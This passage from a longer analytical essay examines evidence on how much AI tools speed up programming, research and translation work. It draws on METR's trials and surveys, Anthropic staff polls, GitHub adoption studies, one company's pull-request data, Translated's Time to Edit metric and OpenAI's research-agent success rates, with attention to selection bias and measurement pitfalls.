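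Although AI tools slowed people down in the trial by Becker and colleagues, their paper also reports signs of growing capability. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on tasks from several of the same projects. They often got the core of the change right but left out documentation or tests, so the maintainers couldn't have used the work as it was. The researchers still considered this immense progress compared with one or two years earlier.

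Some forecasters took the slowdown as a reason to expect important AI milestones later. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said it had lengthened his timelines somewhat. A single measurement of uplift can't show how fast models are improving, but it can move a forecast by changing its starting point. For example, a forecaster might believe that AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast and that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months. If she learns that the true uplift is 1.1x, the gain is 0.1 instead of 0.4. The gain then needs two more doublings to reach any given level, so her forecast moves ten months later even though she expects the same growth rate.

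This reasoning works only if the trial measured the uplift that her forecast depends on. Kokotajlo's forecasts depend on programmers at AI companies, who may have better tools and more practice than METR's developers, and who often write new code. The experts' mistake is more general evidence. They knew that AI models were doing well on programming benchmarks and expected this to save experienced programmers a lot of time. Anyone who had made the same assumption had a reason to make their forecast modestly later. Forecasters would have needed at least one more measurement to conclude that progress itself was slow.

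### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, and some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February but called them an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
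|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR worried most that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some held tasks back, as the opening section described. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

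An invented example shows how such choices lower the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 5 hours by hand. AI would cut eight of them to 4.5 hours and the other two to 1 hour, reducing her total from 50 hours to 38, or by 24%. She doesn't want to risk doing the last two by hand, so she submits only the other eight, and the trial measures a reduction of 10%. A colleague who refuses to take part also has ten 5-hour tasks, and AI would cut each to 2 hours. Across both developers, AI would save 42% of the time, but the trial still measures 10%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit.

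Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI appears less useful than it is. Developers who used agents also found it hard to record their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. If they counted all the time the agent was running, they made AI look slower than it was.

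The refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but METR expects the bias to grow as AI improves. If better tools lead people to withhold more of the tasks where AI helps most, forecasters who track uplift through a series of such trials could see constant uplift while the real figure rises.

The refusals don't by themselves show that AI had become much more useful. Developers in the first trial believed that AI made them faster when it actually slowed them down, and those who refused to work without it may have been making the same mistake. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so it is unclear how many would have agreed to work without AI at the original rate. METR still thinks it likely, from talking to participants, that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

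### Comparing the two trials

The change between the trials is better evidence of progress than either result alone. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates are independent and METR's ranges are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for this drop is about 5% to 50%. This is reasonable evidence that AI became more helpful, although neither group's speed-up in the second trial was clearly different from zero.

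This calculation compares all 16 original developers with the ten who came back, and those ten may have been unusual. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because during 2025 many open-source developers started using agentic tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and had more time to practice. Only a trial that varies the model, as Merali's did, could separate these causes.

The new developers gained less from AI than the returning ones, which is another reason for caution. But Becker and colleagues' explanations imply that AI should help more on smaller, newer projects, and the new group included such projects. The ranges overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, or the new group may have withheld more of the tasks best suited to AI.

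In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo used the second trial to set something like a lower bound of 1.04x on current coding uplift. His own estimate was 2x. The 1.04x is a reasonable floor because selection made the trial's estimate too low and the tools had improved since. It isn't a statistical lower bound, because METR's range for the new developers includes a slowdown of 9%.

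METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. It is also considering giving everyone the same tasks, or assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would prevent developers from choosing tasks according to whether they expect to use AI. But even more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

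Surveys avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers to estimate how AI affected the value of their work. The median estimate was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. The March 2025 estimate is close to the 1.25x that developers in the first trial believed they had gained that spring, when METR measured 0.84x.

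METR found other signs that people overestimate their gains. Its own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of 10x or more. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

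### From 1.25x to 12x at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its own staff how much its models help them, and the answers have risen quickly.

| Model | Date | Reported uplift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1.25x | Median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4x | Geometric mean of a 130-person Slack poll |
| Newest internal model | October 2026 | about 12x | Informal Slack polls |

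The 12x figure was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier for another model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR examined these polls during its investigation of Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this was because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's uplift is not the same as the acceleration of a whole company. METR called the staff's reports "challenging to interpret" in a summary that Mowshowitz quotes.

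The polls are also difficult to check against the pace of Anthropic's progress, which METR put at about twice its earlier level. If labour and computing were equally important and computing stayed constant, a true 12x uplift would raise the pace to about 3.5x, well above METR's estimate. But in Redwood's model, faster researchers speed up only algorithmic progress, which makes up two-thirds of the total. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, which Redwood considers somewhat plausible, algorithmic progress would be 12^0.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. The overall pace would then be 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.1, or about 1.7x. A doubled pace could therefore mean either that the staff overestimate their uplift or that their work matters less to progress than the simpler model assumes.

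METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before. Reviewing the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to a survey about how staff used Claude because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR also noted that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

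### Whether a constant bias cancels

Even if the staff exaggerate, their estimates might still show how fast uplift is growing. The AI Futures Project makes this argument about the rise from 1.25x to 4x, which it says took seven months. It measures growth in the gain (uplift minus one), which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

Now suppose that people always report k times their true gain. Then:

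reported growth = (k × later gain) / (k × earlier gain) = later gain / earlier gain

The k cancels, so the doubling time is right even if every estimate is far too high. The AI Futures Project accepts that this reasoning fails if the bias has grown significantly. It also fails if people exaggerate by a fixed amount, or multiply their whole uplift, instead of only the gain, by a constant. The following table applies different assumptions to the same two reported uplifts, 1.25x and 4x.

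| Assumed bias | True uplift at first | True uplift later | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Reported gain is always twice the true gain | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Reported uplift is always 0.15 too high | 1.10x | 3.85x | 1.4 months |
| Reported uplift is always 1.2 times the true uplift | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Reported gain is accurate at first, three times too large later | 1.25x | 2x | 3.5 months |

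If estimates overstate the gain by the same amount each time, growth looks slower than it is, because the initial gain seems larger than it was. Growth looks faster than it is if the overstatement increases over time.

METR's first trial is a rare case in which researchers measured both felt and actual uplift. The developers reported a gain of 0.25 when the true figure was −0.16. This bias does not cancel, because multiplying a loss by a positive k cannot produce a gain. Anthropic's heavy users also reported 1.25x in September 2025, only a few months after the trial ended. If they had overestimated as much as METR's developers did, Claude would have been slowing them down, and there would be no gain from which to calculate a doubling time. They were probably better at using the tool, so an actual slowdown seems unlikely. But because the starting gain is only 0.25, a modest error in it changes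 the estimated doubling time a lot.

### Reasons to expect a growing bias

The bias could also plausibly grow over time. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report their uplift on new tasks, which include work that was not worth doing before AI. In the opening section's dashboard example, uplift was 4x on new tasks but only 2x on old ones. If people did only the old tasks at first, the two measures would have agreed initially. Later, the reported gain (300%) would be three times the gain on old tasks (100%), as in the table's last row. This would lengthen the doubling time from 2 months to 3.5, even if everyone judged task times correctly.

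The two surveys also asked different groups and used different averages. LessWrong forum user wunan cites another Anthropic report in which heavy users had a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. They can also pull a geometric mean above the median, though they usually affect it less than an ordinary mean. If the median for Mythos Preview had been 3x, for example, the gain would have risen eightfold instead of twelvefold, and the doubling time would have been 2.3 months. The change of respondents may have made the rise look smaller, because the survey for Sonnet 4.5 covered only heavy users, who tended to report larger gains in METR's survey. A comparable group might have reported more than 4x for Mythos Preview.

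The AI Futures Project also corrects for Mythos Preview being more capable than the long-term trend of Anthropic's models predicted. It replaces the model's actual release date with the date on which the trend would have reached the same capability, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This correction is sensible for estimating how uplift depends on capability. It doesn't show that uplift grew more slowly than the staff reported, because they did receive the better model earlier than the trend predicted.

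Kokotajlo's own median for the doubling time is 5 months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think growth is slower. To get 5 months from the staff's reports alone, k would have to grow about 4.5-fold in seven months. Changes in tasks, respondents and averages could each account for part of that large increase. METR's survey, in which the same people answered identically worded questions about both dates, also implies slower growth. A rise from 1.3x to 2x in a year means the gain doubled about every seven months. The respondents mostly worked outside Anthropic and estimated value instead of speed, so their gains may really have grown more slowly than those of Anthropic's staff. They also had to remember how useful AI had been a year before.

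Growth at Anthropic also seems slower in the more recent polls. Between April and October 2026, the multiplier rose from 4x to 12x, so the gain rose from 3 to 11, doubling about every 3.2 months. The difference from the earlier doubling time of 2 months is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the polls were informal and the starting gain of 0.25 was very uncertain.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had raised researchers' uplift above 2x in every economic model he considered. METR published this conclusion with a note that others there disagree. His calculation assumes that code is as concise, and as useful per line, as it was before 2025. The first trial gives reason to doubt this,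 since developers with AI wrote considerably more lines for tasks of similar predicted length.

### Asking better questions

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing and offer finer answer choices. METR would also ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed, and would question managers, or researchers who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more accurately than the tools' users. Redwood Research would look for employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. Both proposals should reduce careless answers, but neither gives respondents a way to see how long their work would have taken without AI.

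To measure growth, it may matter more to ask the same people the same questions each time. METR wants to survey its participants again, which would show whether the uplift they report in 2027 matches the 2.5x they predicted. Researchers would also have to time some of the participants' work with and without AI at each survey to learn how their bias changes.

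## Records of AI tools in use outside the AI companies

Software companies and translation agencies automatically record much of what their workers produce. Researchers who use these records don't have to ask workers to give up AI or to guess how long a job would have taken without it, and can study far more people than they could in a trial. But people choose when to start using a tool and which jobs to give it, so researchers have to find a fair comparison afterward.

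### Three generations of coding tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Unattended agents such as OpenAI's Codex, available since 2025, take a job from the developer and return a finished change for review.

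Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of who used Copilot. Other tools leave traces in public projects. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the date a developer first saves one shows roughly when she adopted the tool.

Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing their output before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had submitted work on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

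Demirer and colleagues also ran the analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that contains no AI. Five to seven months after adopting it, developers were still making 23% more commits (saved sets of related code changes) than the comparison group. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the remaining bias. A bias that large could explain most of the 36% increase in commits measured for autocomplete, although earlier field experiments also found a gain of about 26%. It could explain only a small part of the 109% increase measured for interactive agents. Unattended agents also made commits themselves, equal to 34% of what their users had produced before.

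These effects add up to the paper's headline increase of 180%. This figure is rough, because Demirer and colleagues estimated the effects from different developers in different years. If those who adopted agents in 2025 were already using autocomplete, the effects should multiply, and the total would be about 230%. The figures are also averages of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

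### From written code to released software

The effects shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. After completing some commits, a developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time, the project's developers publish a release, a packaged version that other people can install.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Unattended agents |
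|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

The release effects add up to about 30%, which Demirer and colleagues contrast with the 180% for commits. The contrast is a little unfair because only the commit figure includes unattended agents. Without those agents, commits increase by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases. The release figures also exclude developers who had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so they miss anyone whose first release was possible only because of AI.

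Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model of production in layers. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with further human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. If the output of one layer grows by a factor A and the human work at the next layer stays the same, then:

growth at the next layer = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which the next layer's output rises when its input rises by 1%. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more input can replace human work. If σ is close to 0, the two have to grow together, and extra code is nearly useless without extra review. If σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of reviewers. Below 1, there is a ceiling. With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as the bottleneck formula for a tool that covers only part of a job.

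Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with the bottom layer. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives:

growth in files = (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

That is a 54% increase, close to the measured 51%. Four more steps give a 9% increase in releases, compared with the measured 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only slightly more than 9%.

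The ceiling depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that θ and σ are the same at every layer and that developers can't use the time they save writing code to review it. The low value of σ comes largely from the steep drop between lines and files, and lines of code are the easiest measure for AI to inflate. If autocomplete added less useful code than the line counts suggest, the losses would be spread more evenly over the layers and the estimate of σ would be higher. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its values only suggestive.

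### More apps without more use

New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Android store recovered modestly after shrinking for years, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

Demirer and colleagues could measure usage in all of these stores except SourceForge. They added up the downloads (or ratings, for iPhone apps) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals did not rise in any of the three stores. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%.

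Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps did not even help by matching people's tastes more closely, since more of them would then have reached a modest audience. That conclusion is too strong. Although the share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, more apps reached that audience than before if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period. The flat totals are better evidence that the new apps had little effect on users. The apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

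### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of pull requests merged (accepted into a project) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

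Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because some of that increase may have had other causes, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used the 113 developers who never did to account for general changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46%, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler version of the analysis, which treats the gain as a single step, gives 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these two methods understate the gain because they attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to general changes at the company rather than to AI.

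He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

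The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company responded mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment.

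He and colleagues call their estimates an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect smaller gains. The company they studied was young and enthusiastic about AI, didn't limit spending on AI tools, and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The envelope applies to other companies using the tools of 2025 and early 2026. Later tools could raise output more, even at this company.

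### Better models or more practice

The gain at He and colleagues' company grew from 1.5x after three months of using AI to 2x after nine. The developers may have been learning to use AI better, but Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study. He and colleagues tried to measure a jump in output after each release. When they added a fictitious release in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found an equally large jump. AI use was rising so quickly across the company that any date would have looked like the start of an improvement. They concluded that they could not separate the effect of newer models from the effect of practice.

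Demirer and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of better models from the effect of practice. They looked only at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so everyone in the group had about the same amount of practice at any given time. The effect on commits declined and then held steady while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Practice should have produced more gradual growth. Among early users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, the effect did not grow after the first weeks, and the model behind the tool did not change during that period.

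Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than users' learning, drove most of the growth. This is plausible, but the comparison with autocomplete is weaker than it looks, because accepting suggestions takes much less learning than directing an agent. Anthropic also kept changing the software around the model. The conclusion depends on a single jump in one group of enthusiasts, and the fictitious release in the study by He and colleagues gives some reason to distrust that jump. The evidence favours the view that better models contributed to the growth, but it does not show by how much.

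### Seconds per word

The clearest long-term record of one kind of AI tool comes from translation. Translated, an Italian company that sells translation services, measures how long professional translators take to correct a machine's suggestions. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* defines this measure, which Translated calls Time to Edit, as the time a translator spends correcting a passage divided by the number of words in it. If a translator needs 40 seconds to correct a 20-word sentence, the Time to Edit is 2 seconds per word.

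In 2011, Translated settled on measuring how many seconds per word professional translators take to correct a machine's translation. According to its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the data cover more than 2 billion suggestions, in subjects from literature to technical manuals. The average was about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and had fallen to 2 seconds when The Next Web (2023) reported the results. In its announcement, Translated (2022) projected that top professionals would eventually take no more time to correct a machine's translation than a colleague's. It expected to reach this point, at about 1 second per word, in around five years, or about 2028.

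Unlike counts of code, this measure tracks the human work that remains after the machine has finished, so a translator's limited time doesn't hide an improvement in the suggestions. But Translated has a commercial interest in the result, and its record doesn't isolate the model's effect either. Translators may have become faster at editing, Translated may have improved the editing software, and clients may have sent easier texts. Calculating an uplift would also require knowing how long the same professionals would take to translate from scratch.

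Translated described the trend as surprisingly linear, and the forecast depends on it remaining linear. The time fell from 3.5 seconds to 2 over about seven and a half years, or 0.2 seconds a year, and at that rate it would reach 1 second after five more years. But the same two figures fit a fall of about 7% a year, and at that rate reaching 1 second would take nine years. The linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero in about 2033, and a translator needs time to read even a perfect translation.

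The forecast can't be judged yet because its predicted date is still ahead. By late 2026, the straight line would put Time to Edit at about 1.25 seconds, and the constant percentage decline would put it at about 1.5. Translated published its forecast three weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, so relying on it also meant assuming that the old pace would continue after the move to large language models. Parity, if it comes, would be measured by how long professionals take to correct translations on one company's platform, and two translations can take equally long to correct even if one contains more serious mistakes.

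### Which tasks people bring

Unlike translators, who correct whatever text the client sends, users of a general assistant decide what to ask. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) does the same with about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. In its data, 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with an estimated 4% in Anthropic's index. The tenfold gap is not evidence that Claude was more capable than ChatGPT, because the two indexes cover different users and assistants and set different minimum numbers of conversations for counting a task as present.

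A task can appear in an index of AI use because AI does it well, or because many people tried it once and gave up. Somerstep and colleagues therefore tested a model, Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 invented work scenarios from nine occupations. It got about 60% of the required tool calls right and scored an average of 4.1 out of 5 for following the intended steps. They found that the model could carry out a larger share of the scenarios than people's use of AI would suggest, which shows why adoption is a poor measure of capability. However, Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools, so its results on real work could be quite different.

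Recording whether each conversation succeeded would help, but success rates would still depend on which tasks people choose to bring. METR gives every model the same tasks, including long ones that it will probably fail. Users are more likely to bring a long task when they expect the assistant to manage it, and they can correct the assistant along the way. Success should therefore fall more slowly with task length in real conversations than in METR's tests, so a time horizon calculated from conversations would be longer for the same model.

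Users also change their requests when the models improve. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of the code editor Cursor, whose users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Most of the increase was in more complex tasks. A shift toward harder tasks can hide an improvement in the model, as it did for the programmer in the opening section whose success rate stayed at 50%. But longer tasks don't prove that a model is better, as the lengthening Claude Code sessions showed. To separate these effects, an analyst needs success rates for tasks of similar length and difficulty, from similar users, at the two dates being compared.

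### Weak models or bottlenecks after them

A 20% increase in releases could mean that interactive agents write a lot of code that isn't much good, or that the code is good but people can't review, test and publish it any faster. A forecaster would draw opposite conclusions about the models from these explanations.

If the code were poor, reviewers should reject more of it and developers should have to undo more changes later. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. These results fit a shortage of reviewers better than poor code, but they are not conclusive, because the company had also relaxed its reviews and some defects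 take much longer than a few weeks to appear.

Automated review doesn't necessarily remove the shortage. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. In *Position*, a theoretical paper, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue that a company's hierarchy, incentives and goals can cancel the benefits of capable AI. They also argue that a company will measure a large gain if it counts the kind of output AI readily produces.

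Comparing generations of tools is a better test of the models. If we assume that interactive agents, like autocomplete, only produce more code, we can use Demirer and colleagues' formula, with the values they fitted to autocomplete, to predict how much of the 741% increase in lines of code should reach each later layer.

| Weekly output | Predicted if agents only write more code | Measured |
|---|---|---|
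| Files changed | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +20% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +20% |

The measured effects are two to three times the predictions. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, for example by editing several files consistently or summarising changes for reviewers. An unchanged bottleneck could not produce the larger effects, so they are evidence that the tool has new abilities. This evidence is strong for pull requests but weaker for releases, where large standard errors leave the difference between autocomplete's 10% and the agents' 20% only just statistically significant. The people who adopted agents in 2025 may also have differed from those who adopted autocomplete in 2022.

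The two explanations also overlap. People review AI's code partly because they can't rely on it, so some of the bottleneck comes from the models' weakness and should ease as they become more reliable. The small gain in older repositories at He and colleagues' company may be another sign of that weakness, since developers working on them had the same tools and the same target as those working on newer code. App users' limited attention, however, would hold back sales of even flawless software.

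These records are good evidence of direct impact, but the level of final output is much weaker evidence about the models because bottlenecks limit it. A forecaster can learn more by watching whether each new generation of tools takes over a later stage of the work, and whether defects stay rare over several years as people review less of the code.

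## AI companies' records of their own research agents

AI companies can see much that outsiders have to infer from commits and releases. They have the transcripts of their staff's sessions with AI agents, so they know what each researcher asked for and can often find out whether the agent succeeded. Their staff also use new models before customers do. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures on how well agents do the companies' research work. These figures bear more directly on how useful AI is for building better AI than anything in the previous sections, but each company chose what to publish about its own products.

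### How OpenAI scores its agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate, so an agent could meet it and still fail most of the time.

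OpenAI also published success rates for tasks in coding-agent sessions from across its research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

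OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The trend would also be wrong if the share of unclear tasks changed over time, for example because researchers began to delegate more open-ended work.

OpenAI's November report uses a stricter measure, counting only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology for this comparison, so these figures can't safely be treated as a continuation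 of the September chart.

Counting only unaided successes understates how useful the agents are. If an agent does most of a six-hour job and a researcher spends 20 minutes correcting it, she has saved more than five hours. But unaided success is a better indicator of the agent's capability, because it excludes results that depended on the researcher's corrections.

The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table lists OpenAI's estimates for August to October, including two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

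| Task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Among broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

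Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Three hours of monitoring a training run and three hours of writing inference code fall into the same time band, but each check of the run may be simple, while the code may involve dozens of decisions, any of which can break the result.

### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success doesn't measure the effect of better models alone. A shift to harder jobs completely hid an improvement in the opening section's example, and it makes an improvement look like a decline in the invented example below.

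| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 50% | 70% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 25% |
| Hard tasks as a share of all tasks | 10% | 60% |
| Overall success | 46% | 43% |

The agent improves on both easier and harder tasks, but its overall success rate falls because researchers who trust it more give it harder work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

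The overall success rate can also rise when the agent hasn't improved. If an agent consistently succeeds on 50% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and hard tasks fall from 60% of the mix to 10%, its overall success rate rises from 26% to 46%. Even if its success rates dropped to 45% and 5%, the overall rate would still rise to 41%. This could happen just because researchers learned which tasks aren't worth delegating.

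The usual remedy is to hold the mix fixed. The improved agent in the table would go from 46% to 65.5% with the first period's mix, a gain of 19.5 points, and from 26% to 43% with the second period's mix, a gain of 17 points. Both calculations show a clear improvement that the overall rate hides.

OpenAI's time bands partly control for changes in the mix of tasks, since a shift toward longer tasks moves work from one band to another. Such a shift is well documented outside the company. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for a task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

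The mix of tasks within a band can still change, however. OpenAI classified the text its researchers' agents produced between January and August and found notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in the November figures. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% may therefore come from a shift toward work that agents do well.

A change in the kinds of work given to the agents is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The highest and lowest success rates in OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work are 54 points apart. If the rate for each kind had stayed constant, a 23-point rise would require at least 43% of all tasks in the band to move from the kind with the lowest rate to the kind with the highest. This check is rough, because the breakdown covers tasks of all lengths and researchers may also have picked easier jobs of each kind.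 But a shift that large in seven months seems less plausible than some real improvement in the agents.

OpenAI could test this directly by giving October's agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the files as they were then. The comparison would still measure the model and its harness together, but researchers' choices could no longer affect it.

### Spending and activity

OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more than they did in the summer. The company values their usage at the list prices it charges customers:

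| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

List prices differ from OpenAI's own computing costs, and researchers do not pay these bills themselves. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that the increase in spending can reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in the models' behaviour and the harness. If every researcher switched to a model at twice the price and changed nothing else, spending would double.

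Running time has a similar weakness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Agents may have become good enough to work unsupervised, but a researcher also triples the running time by starting three attempts at one job and keeping the best, which she has more reason to do if the agent is unreliable.

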